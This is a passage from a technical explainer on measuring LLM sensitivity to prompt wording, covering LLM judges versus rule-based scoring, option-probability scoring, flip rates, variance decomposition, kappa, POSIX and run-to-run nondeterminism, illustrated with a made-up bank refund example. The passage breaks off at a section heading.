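An LLM judge can take the question into account. The tester gives it the question and both answers and asks whether they match, or has it compare each answer separately with the correct one. LLM judges handle unusual phrasing well but are often too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews one comparison on competition mathematics in which an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same test accepted no wrong answers and rejected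 10.4% of right ones. A judge that accepts a third of wrong answers will miss many cases where a model is right under one wording and wrong under another. The paper also cites a stricter model checker that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

The tester has to use the same method for every wording. Faghih and colleagues applied the same normalisation and grading criteria to all the paraphrases of a question, and combined the verdicts of several judges. Even then, a judge may itself be sensitive to wording, as discussed in the section on random variation. Long texts such as summaries need different methods.

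Refusals need their own category. Suppose the right answer to the late-fee complaint is YES, and a model answers NO to one version and declines to answer the other. Correctness scoring marks both as wrong and finds no change. Leaving refusals out of the data also hides the change. At the bank, however, the NO leads to a rejection letter, while the refusal probably sends the complaint to a member of staff. Two refusals worded differently should count as the same answer.

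Searching for words like "cannot" is a poor way to find refusals, especially in audited work. "The bank cannot refund this fee" is a decision, while "I cannot advise on this complaint" is a refusal to make one.

### Scoring by option probabilities

For multiple-choice questions, a tester can skip the written answer and look at the probability the model assigns to each option. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes two versions, which score either the option's letter or its full text. For full text, the usual score is the log-likelihood, which adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens:

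log-likelihood of an option = Σ log p(token | prompt and the option's earlier tokens)

The highest score counts as the model's answer. Since every extra token adds another negative number, the sum favours short options. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore divides it by the number of tokens. In this made-up example, that changes the answer:

| Option | Probability of each token | Sum of logs | Average per token |
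|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Refund the late fee | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −1.43 | −0.36 |

Using the sum gives "No" and using the average gives the refund, even with the same model and prompt. The wording of the options also affects the scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* found that this effect persisted in models with up to 120 billion parameters.

A more basic problem is that the highest-scoring option may not be the one the model would write. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that first-token probabilities often don't match what models generate. If a model is about to write "The answer is B", its first token will be "The". The probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point may all be tiny, and the largest of them is weak evidence of which answer would follow.

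Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities anyway, as with GPT-3.5 in the layout tests described earlier. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that GPT-4o provided them for only the 20 most likely tokens, and that Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 provided none.

### Is wording sensitivity a scoring artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the wording sensitivity reported in earlier research came from rigid scoring. They tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, using 12 instruction templates for each benchmark and greedy decoding throughout. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in whether the options had letters or numbers, and in how they asked for the reply.

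They scored the results in two ways. For the rigid method, they used option probabilities on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap on questions about stories, and answer extraction with algebraic checks on mathematics. They had no rigid method for SimpleQA. For the other method, they gave an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had it judge whether the response matched the correct answer.

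The difference was large for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was 90%. Most ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so 25% is about what random guessing would achieve. The low scores probably came from rigid scoring misreading the model's answers, not from the model knowing less science under some templates. For example, one template told the model to begin its reply with "I have chosen option", and first-token probabilities are misleading in that situation.

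Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation. For K models it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the change in a model's rank between two templates. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With four models, if two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates, along with a result from human grading:

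| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
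| SimpleQA (short facts) | None | 0.81 | 88% |

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, both correlations cover only the four open models. With all seven models, the judge's correlations rise to between 0.90 and 0.95, partly because the commercial models are stronger. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models all averaged above 93%, while the open models averaged about 90% or less. The correlation of 0.50 for GPQA-Diamond shows that the ranking of similar models can still depend on the template, even with a judge.

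For mathematics, the rule-based method simplified expressions and tested whether they were equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. So a rule-based method can work well if it allows for the different forms a right answer can take. Failing to allow for them helps explain what went wrong elsewhere.

Hua and colleagues also considered other explanations. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave almost the same results. Older models' results also became much steadier when a judge graded the answers, so the improvement isn't just due to newer models being more robust. A lenient judge, which would make any model look stable, is an unlikely explanation overall. Three students graded 3,600 of the answers, and the judge's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest,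 at 0.67, for the questions about stories, on which the students also agreed least with one another.

But the same human grading is evidence against the broader claim that wording has little effect on answers. The students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Across the templates, the model's answers were either all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond.

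A model's average accuracy can stay the same even when its individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two templates, but 10 of the 80 are different questions. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but 20 questions switch between right and wrong, 10 in each direction. This happens in the mathematics benchmark, where rankings are very stable but correctness stays the same on just 68% of questions.

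The 73% includes only questions that were marked the same under all 12 templates, so the chance that any one rewording changes the result is lower than 27%. Hua and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two sets of marks, of 0.81 across the templates. With two possible marks, chance agreement is at least 50%, so two templates picked at random disagreed on at most (1 − 0.81)/2, or 9.5%, of questions. For GPQA-Diamond, the limit is 16%.

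Some of those disagreements may not come from wording alone. The students had instructions to mark ambiguous answers as wrong, so a less clear reply could count as a flip. The mathematics templates also came with different worked examples, which give the model different information. However, these results use correctness scoring, so a model that chose a different wrong option each time would count as stable. If each question has one right answer, value scoring could lower the 73% but not raise it.

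The evidence supports Hua and colleagues on benchmark scores and rankings, where bad scoring can create most of the apparent sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't justify ignoring wording in individual decisions. For example, a bank's model could approve the same number of refunds under two prompt templates but for different customers, so the bank would learn little from the matching totals.

### When a reworded prompt changes the format

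Sometimes a rewording changes the form of the reply but not the decision. A model that answered YES to the late-fee complaint might respond to a reworded prompt with, "The payment appears to have been on time, so a refund would be reasonable." In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) call this switch from a requested label to conversational prose "output-mode collapse."

Liu and Meng wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts and tested five small models at a temperature of zero. When the original prompt called for a label or a choice, only about 22% of the replies to its variants contained the correct label as a whole word. They report that the other 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. The type of task predicted this collapse better than the model did.

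The 78% rate does not mean that the models' decisions changed that often. The late-fee reply above, for example, gives a clear decision without using the word YES or NO. Some of the variants also expanded on the original request, which may itself lead to a longer reply. And if a rewording leaves out "answer YES or NO only", it no longer asks for the same format as the original.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, separate a model's decision from the format of its reply more clearly. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news excerpts into four categories and reply in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. Each reply had to contain the category, a short quotation and three key phrases. All four versions of the instructions stated these requirements.

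Qwen2.5-7B included readable JSON in 98.6% of its replies to the original instructions and 31.2% of its replies to one of the rewordings. Yet when the researchers searched the reply text for the category instead of relying on the JSON, it matched the original category 94.1% of the time. Random variation can't explain the drop in readable JSON, because the original instructions produced JSON in all three repeat runs for 98.4% of the excerpts. In one example, the model correctly chose "Sports" both times, but after the rewording it left out the brackets around its list of key phrases, which made the JSON invalid. Other models, including Mistral-7B and Hermes-3, produced JSON at least 96% of the time with every version.

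Whether this counts as a failure depends on what happens to the reply. A missing bracket makes no difference if an employee reads it, but if software has to read the decision and issue the refund, the case may stall, go to a member of staff or default to no refund. If it defaults to no refund, the customer loses $35 even though the model made the right decision. A tester who used only an LLM judge would see about 94% agreement and miss the problem.

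For an automated workflow, the tester should run the outputs through the software that will read them in practice, and record for each prompt both the decision and whether the software could use it. A change in the decision needs a different fix from a change in format, and a combined rate would not show which fix the bank needs.

Formats can also include length limits or required phrases. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models on 541 prompts with requirements that code can check, such as "at least 400 words". GPT-5 met the requirements for 95.9% of the original prompts. The share fell to 90.4% when it had to meet them for the original and all three rephrasings, so it failed at least one rephrasing of about 30 of the 519 prompts it had first handled correctly. For the weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the share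 fell from 58.0% to 41.4%.

Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-5 passed all ten versions of a prompt in 78.4% of cases. Six of the ten versions add a requirement or change the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Passing all ten is a useful test of reliability, but only the drop to 90.4% comes from prompts that ask for the same thing.

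## Calculating rates of inconsistency

Once a tester has marked every answer, the results form a grid with a row for each question and a column for each wording. In this made-up grid, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one:

| Question | Original | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
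| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All four | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On B and C, the model is right under some wordings and wrong under others. These changes cancel out, so the model scores 50% under every wording and the bottom row alone shows no effect of wording. The measured rate of inconsistency therefore depends on the formula used.

### Six rates from the same grid

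In these formulas, N is the number of questions, n is the number of wordings of each question, and k is the number of wordings under which the model gets a particular question right.

| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Accuracy under the best wording minus accuracy under the worst | 50% − 50% = 0 |
| Questions with a flip in correctness | Questions where k is neither 0 nor n, divided by N | 2/4 = 50% |
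| Mismatch with the majority | Questions where the original's mark differs from the most common mark, divided by N | 2/4 = 50% |
| Strict accuracy | Questions where k = n, divided by N | 1/4 = 25% |
| Any-wording accuracy | Questions where k is at least 1, divided by N | 3/4 = 75% |
| Mean pairwise disagreement | k(n − k) divided by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, averaged over questions | (0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.30 |

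For the last rate, B has two right marks and three wrong ones, so 2 × 3 = 6 of its 10 pairs of wordings disagree. Pairwise disagreement can also be calculated from the answers themselves. If five wordings of a complaint yield refunds of $35, $35, $35, $25 and $70, only the three pairs of $35 answers agree, so pairwise disagreement is 0.7. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) reports observed agreement instead, which is one minus pairwise disagreement, or 0.3 in this example.

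Faghih and colleagues use four of the six rates, all except spread and pairwise disagreement. They also split the mismatches by direction. The model gets questions A and B right in the original wording but gets B wrong in most wordings, so 50% of the original successes are reversed. It gets C and D wrong in the original wording but gets one of them right in most wordings. A mismatch therefore does not show whether to trust the original answer or the majority answer.

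Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows. This is reasonable for their open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare. It would work poorly for a YES or NO task, because guessing at random on each of five wordings gives at least one correct answer 97% of the time.

The term "flip rate" can refer to different measures. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays, defines it as the share of questions on which at least one paraphrase changes the original answer. On the grid, that is 50%. But the caption of the paper's main results describes the figures as flip rates per paraphrase. On the grid, 6 of 16 paraphrases change the original answer, or 37.5%, and comparing every pair of wordings gives a disagreement rate of 30%. All three rates are legitimate, so a reader needs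 to know which one a paper reports.

The choice of rate may matter less for comparing models. On a subset of 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that their flip rate and the rate over all pairs correlated at 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues ask how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from the questions and how much from the prompts. They use variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For the grid, the calculation has three steps:

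1. The mean of all 20 marks is 0.5. Every mark is either 0 or 1, so each is 0.5 from the mean, and the total variance is 0.5² = 0.25.
2. The shares right for the four questions are 1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Their squared distances from 0.5 are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. This is the variance between questions.
3. Within a row, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share right. That gives 0, 0.24, 0.24 and 0, which average 0.12. This is the variance within questions.

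The two parts always add up to the total:

total variance = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p) within questions

Here, the total is 0.25 = 0.13 + 0.12. Romanou and colleagues attribute the second part to the prompts. Their brittleness score is that part's share of the total, which is 0.12/0.25, or 48%. To score several benchmarks together, they sum each part across the benchmarks before dividing. The method resembles the one in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which splits total variance into data variance and prediction variance.

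A score of 48% does not mean that wording changes 48% of answers or causes 48% of errors. The variance within questions contains the same information as pairwise disagreement, on a different scale. Multiplying it by 2n/(n − 1), which is 2.5 for five wordings, gives 0.30 again. What the brittleness score adds is the division by total variance, and total variance depends on accuracy. Consider two models that each answer 100 questions and are unstable on ten:

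| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right under every wording | 90 | 45 |
| Questions right under half the wordings | 10 | 10 |
| Questions wrong under every wording | 0 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Variance within questions | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Total variance | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Brittleness score | 53% | 10% |

Rewording affects both models equally, but X's score is five times as high because X has no questions that it always gets wrong. Romanou and colleagues note a version of this problem, suggesting that some benchmarks have high brittleness scores because modern models have nearly mastered them. The score is therefore a poor way to compare the stability of models with very different accuracy, unless the variance within questions is reported with it.

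The split also combines two effects that a bank would want to separate. One wording may be better or worse across all questions, or it may help on some questions and hurt on others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates these into a prompt effect and an interaction between prompt and item, and also has terms for the model, the temperature and repeated runs. In the grid, every column averages 50%, so the prompt effect is zero and the whole 0.12 is interaction. If the columns were instruction templates for deciding on refunds, a prompt effect would mean that some templates are more accurate overall, and an interaction would mean that the choice of template changes which customers get the right decision.

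Randomness can also inflate the share of variation attributed to prompts. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their measure of variation within questions includes random differences that would appear even if the prompt stayed the same, and they describe their prompt share as an upper bound. Bellibatlu and colleagues account for this by comparing agreement across wordings with agreement across repeats of one prompt, a method covered in the next section.

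### Scores for graded answers

Right and wrong marks don't suit a task such as writing a letter to a customer, where quality varies by degree. The PromptSensiScore from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, extends pairwise disagreement to such tasks. For each question it averages the absolute difference between the scores under every pair of prompts:

S = Σ |score under prompt i − score under prompt j| / number of pairs

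The final score is the average of S over all questions. If an LLM judge gives three versions of a letter 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the differences between pairs are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and S is their average, 0.13. If the scores are only 0 or 1, the result equals the mean pairwise disagreement, which is 0.30 for the grid.

The calculation needs an answer key or a judge's scores. It cannot detect a change from one wrong answer to another, or between two very different letters of equal quality.

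Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a score below 0.1 as highly robust, but note that some tasks need more robustness. That threshold is too easy for accurate models to meet. With 12 prompts per question, as in their tests, a model with 95% accuracy cannot score above about 0.10 when answers are marked right or wrong, however its errors are distributed, because it makes too few errors for its answers to differ more often. This limit may help explain why the score fell roughly in a straight line as accuracy rose on the easier datasets they tested.

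### Measuring disagreement without an answer key

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a measure for tasks where the model picks from a fixed list of labels. They call it sensitivity, and it is the entropy of the model's answers across rewordings, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

sensitivity = −Σ q ln q / ln C

C is the number of possible labels, and q is a label's average probability across the prompts. If the tester has only one answer per prompt, q is the share of prompts that yield the label. Sensitivity is 0 if every prompt yields the same label and 1 if the labels are equally common. If the four questions in the grid had YES or NO answers, questions B and C would each score 0.97, and the average across all four would be 0.49.

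Entropy gives more weight to rare disagreements than pairwise disagreement does. Suppose 29 of 30 wordings yield YES and one yields NO. The question counts as a full flip, its entropy-based sensitivity is 0.21, and its pairwise disagreement is 0.07. All three figures are correct, but they would give an auditor very different impressions of the same case.

Since the measure needs no answer key, a complaints desk could use it to find cases for staff to check. Errica and colleagues did something similar with TREC, a dataset of questions to be sorted by the type of answer they call for. They tested Llama 3 70B with 30 rephrasings of the task description and found that the ten questions with the highest sensitivity were all about dates, such as "When is the summer solstice?" The model was inconsistent about whether dates belonged in the category "Number".

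They added a sentence to the prompt saying that they did. Across the ten questions and 30 rephrasings, correct answers rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Some improvement was likely anyway, because Errica and colleagues chose the questions for their instability, but the questions' common theme makes it more plausible that the added sentence helped. The measure requires 30 calls to the model for every case and does not extend directly to free text.

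Errica and colleagues also define a measure called consistency, though it doesn't measure whether a model agrees with itself across wordings. It compares the answers to two different questions that have the same correct label:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |q for the first question − q for the second question|

Suppose the right answer to all four questions in the grid is YES. The model answers YES to B 40% of the time and to C 60% of the time, so their consistency is 0.8. The consistency of A and D is 0, even though rewording affects neither of them. The measure is meant for diagnosis. If rewordings cause similar mistakes across a whole category, a better prompt may fix them, while scattered mistakes suggest that the problem may lie with the model. Calculating consistency requires an answer key. A high value is not good in itself, because a model that always answers YES has perfect consistency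 and one that guesses at random comes close.

### Measuring changes in probability

A model can give the same answer to two prompts but be much less sure of it the second time. The POSIX index, from Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, captures this by checking how much the probability of a response changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. For n equivalent prompts x₁ to xₙ, with responses y₁ to yₙ, it is:

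ψ = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |ln [P(yⱼ given xᵢ) / P(yⱼ given xⱼ)]|

Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ, and dividing by it stops long responses from dominating. The index for a dataset is the average of ψ over all its equivalence sets. Chatterjee and colleagues want the index to rise when a model gives more distinct responses, when those responses are more evenly spread, when their meanings are less alike, and when the probability of the same response varies more.

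The next table applies the formula to pairs of prompts with a one-token answer, YES or NO. The first two rows are the close case and the clear case from the late-fee example.

| Probability of YES under each prompt | Greedy answers | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 52% and 49.5% | YES, then NO | 0.05 |
| 95% and 94.5% | YES both times | 0.005 |
| 99% and 60% | YES both times | 0.50 |

The third pair scores ten times as high as the first, although the decision changes only in the first. The index can therefore detect a loss of confidence that answer-based rates miss, but it isn't a substitute for them, because in a complaint file the reversal from YES to NO matters far more than a loss of confidence.

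The index has no upper limit, which makes its values hard to judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 1.11 for changes of template and 0.11 for paraphrases. This means that changing the template typically changed a response's probability per token by a factor of about 3, and paraphrasing changed it by a factor of about 1.1. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that two responses with the same meaning but different words can raise the index.

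POSIX can be calculated without an answer key, but it requires the probability of a given response under a prompt that did not produce it, which mostly limits it to open models. The number of probabilities is the square of the number of prompts, so five prompts require 25 and twenty require 400. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the source of the earlier "Answer" and "ANSWER" example, scores changes inside the model.

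### Choosing a measure by its use

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that no single measure suits everyone, and that the right one depends on why someone is testing the model. They propose three, all based on the model's accuracy under each instruction template:

| Use | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Building a product around one fixed template | Maximum performance | Accuracy under the best template |
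| Reporting how well a new model performs | Average performance | Mean accuracy over all templates |
| Choosing a model for many tasks, with prompts that users can see | Combined score | Maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)] |

On a task that required picking a rhyming word, for example, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for the highest maximum performance, at 74%, but averaged only 17% over all the templates. Its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32. A model with a maximum of 50% and an average of 45% would score 0.48 and be a safer choice for a product where users write their own prompts. A company with one carefully tested template might still prefer Falcon.

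The highest-scoring template will usually look better than it is, because luck helps decide which one comes first. Mizrahi and colleagues tested an average of 240 templates per task on one benchmark, with 100 examples for each template. If 240 templates were all truly 50% accurate and their errors were independent, the highest score would still be about 64%. The developer therefore has to check the top template on new examples, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise.

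The wider study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances, and showed that a benchmark with a single template could rank models unreliably. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order and approaches 0 as the rankings diverge. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder ones. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp came first under one template and ninth under another.

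Most of those models were small by today's standards, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for the harder tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from rigid scoring. The case for matching the measure to its use doesn't depend on those numbers. But the paper's three measures don't cover every use, because they all average over the questions first, which hides any flips that cancel out. If the columns of the grid were templates, for example, the maximum and the average would both be 50%, and the combined score would include no penalty for instability. Someone who has to defend individual decisions needs a measure that compares answers case by case.

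### Sets of different sizes

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently for every wording. The chance that a question flips is 1 minus the chance that all the answers are right or all are wrong. For five wordings, that is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵, or 41%. The same model looks much worse with twenty:

| | 5 wordings | 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a flip in correctness | 41% | 88% |
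| Strict accuracy | 59% | 12% |
| Mean pairwise disagreement | 18% | 18% |

In practice, some questions are easy under any wording, so answers to different wordings of a question are not independent, and the rate will usually climb more slowly. Still, adding wordings can never reduce the share of questions with a flip or raise strict accuracy. It can also never lower any-wording accuracy, so a model can look more capable just because the tester tried more wordings.

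A comparison between two studies therefore needs either pairwise disagreement or sets of the same size. A tester can reduce larger sets to a common size by calculation, without running the model again. If a question has k right answers in n wordings, the chance of a flip in a random subset of m wordings is

1 − [C(k, m) + C(n − k, m)] / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For a question with 18 right answers in 20 wordings, a random five include a flip 45% of the time.

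The variance split has a milder version of the problem. If the wordings are a random sample, the estimated variance within questions averages 80% of its true value with five wordings and 95% with twenty. Multiplying it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of wordings per question, corrects this.

Sets can also vary in size within one test, because some questions are easier to paraphrase than others. A question with twenty wordings has 190 pairs, while one with five has only 10. Pooling all the pairs would give the first question 19 times as much weight. Calculating a rate for each question and then averaging the rates gives every question the same weight.

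### Agreement by chance

Two wordings of a prompt can often agree by chance when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose a bank's model approves refunds for 95% of complaints under each of two wordings. If the two sets of answers were independent, both wordings would yield YES for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of complaints and NO for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% of complaints.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could:

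κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the wordings agree on 92% of complaints, κ is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or only 0.16. The counts for 1,000 complaints show why:

| | Second wording: YES | Second wording: NO |
|---|---|---|
| First wording: YES | 910 | 40 |
| First wording: NO | 40 | 10 |

Of the 50 customers refused a refund under the first wording, 40 would have received one under the second. Although the overall agreement rate is 92%, only one in five refusals stayed the same after the rewording, and refusals are the decisions that customers are most likely to challenge.

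But kappa can also mislead, because it depends heavily on how common each answer is. If the model approved half the refunds under each wording, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84, although the same number of customers would get different decisions. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. If the model approves every refund under both wordings, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Reporting the four counts avoids both problems, since a reader can calculate either the agreement rate or kappa from them.

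### Which number answers which question

For the late-fee complaint, the most direct measure is pairwise disagreement in the decision itself. It estimates how often two customers with the same facts would get different decisions if their letters were like the ones tested. Other questions need other numbers:

| Question | Number to use | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often would two equivalent letters get different decisions? | Mean pairwise disagreement in answers | Several wordings per case |
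| On how many cases did any tested wording change the decision? | Share of cases with a flip in the answer, with the number of wordings | Several wordings per case |
| How many refusals would another wording reverse? | Counts of each pair of answers | Two wordings per case |
| Which cases should staff check first? | Sensitivity of each case, as Errica and colleagues define it | Many wordings per case and a fixed list of labels |
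| How often does the current template disagree with most alternatives? | Mismatch with the majority | Several templates |
| How many questions does the model get right under every wording tested? | Strict accuracy, with the number of wordings | An answer key |
| How far could a benchmark score move with another template? | Spread, with the number of templates | An answer key |
| Which template should a product use? | Maximum performance, checked on new examples | An answer key |
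| Does rewording change the model's confidence even when the answer stays the same? | POSIX | Token probabilities |

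## Separating the effect of wording from random variation

A model can give different answers to the same prompt sent twice, so a disagreement rate between two wordings doesn't show by itself that the wording mattered. Suppose the bank puts 1,000 complaints to its model in two equivalent versions, and the decisions differ on 60. If sending the first version twice would also have produced 50 differences, rewording explains few of the 60, but if it would have produced none, rewording explains all of them. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs a repeat baseline, which is how often the model gives the same answer when the identical prompt is sent again.

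### Why identical prompts get different answers

Sampling is the obvious cause of random variation between runs of the same prompt. If a model gives YES a probability of 80% and NO a probability of 20%, and the software samples from those probabilities, two runs will give different answers 32% of the time.

Answers can vary even with greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

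The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model's logits come from very long sums. A shared server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the sums. Since batches grow when the server is busy, the same complaint can get slightly different logits at noon and at midnight. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the fix slowed a test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

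Fixing the random seed, which is meant to make sampling repeatable, does not guarantee identical answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy decoding can still give different results with a fixed seed.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the tokens a small model preferred when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62 steps, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. For comparison, the gap in the late-fee example was 0.08 in the close case and 2.94 in the clear one. Processing the text alone twice produced no changes. In a coarser number format, a similar test produced 320 changes.

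Even when each token rarely differs, a long answer has many chances to differ somewhere. On school-level maths problems, 53.8% of one model's full answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes. A one-word decision has fewer chances to differ, unless the model writes out its reasoning first.

A tester can easily miss this variation. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batch size affected more than half of the steps in texts of 256 tokens and none in texts of 512. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt led to a different answer in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. Repeats sent during a quiet hour may therefore all agree, even if the live system's answers vary at other times. Mixing the repeats with the reworded prompts in a single run is safer, because both are then tested under the same conditions. It also prevents a model update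 between two runs from being mistaken for an effect of wording.

### Two causes in one flip rate

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested both repetition and rewording. Two small OpenAI models judged which of two responses was better on 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same task. The median across tasks was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of tasks had rates above 20%. The two responses were deliberately similar in quality, so close calls were likely. Their order also varied at random between runs, so some of the 13.6% may come from the order rather than from randomness in the judges' answers.

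A second wording of the instructions changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be random, because each verdict was the majority of only 20 runs. If a judge is equally likely to choose either response, two sets of 20 runs will often have different majorities even when the wording is the same. Without a second set of runs on the original wording, nobody can say how many of the five changes came from rewording.

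More runs reduce the random variation. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But taking a majority over many runs of one wording does not reduce the effect of that wording.

### JudgeSense

The JudgeSense benchmark, from Bellibatlu and colleagues, includes a repeat baseline for every judge. It has 880 items from datasets with human labels:

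| Task | Items | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 250 | Whether a statement is correct, YES or NO |
| Coherence | 250 | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 |
| Relevance | 250 | Which of two passages better matches a query about COVID-19 |
| Preference | 130 | Which of two responses is better |

Each judge received every item with two wordings of the instruction, and received each wording twice. One factuality instruction was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another was "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The statement being judged stayed the same. The researchers tested 25 judges, all at temperature zero except Claude Opus 4.7, which does not accept a temperature setting.

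The main result for each judge and task is a difference between two rates:

difference = agreement across wordings − agreement on repeats

A negative difference means the judge's answers match less often when the wording changes than when it stays the same. The calculation doesn't use an answer key, so it measures stability, not accuracy.

Two judges' results on coherence show why both rates matter:

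| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |

Haiku almost always gave the same rating to an identical prompt, so nearly all of its changes came from rewording. DeepSeek changed its rating 33% of the time when the prompt was identical and 38% of the time when it was reworded. Rewording therefore changed DeepSeek's rating more often than Haiku's, which changed 21% of the time, even though DeepSeek looks about four times as stable when judged only by the difference between its two rates. A bank that wants equivalent letters to get the same decision should look at how often ratings change after rewording (the first column) before looking at that difference (the last column).

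### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive

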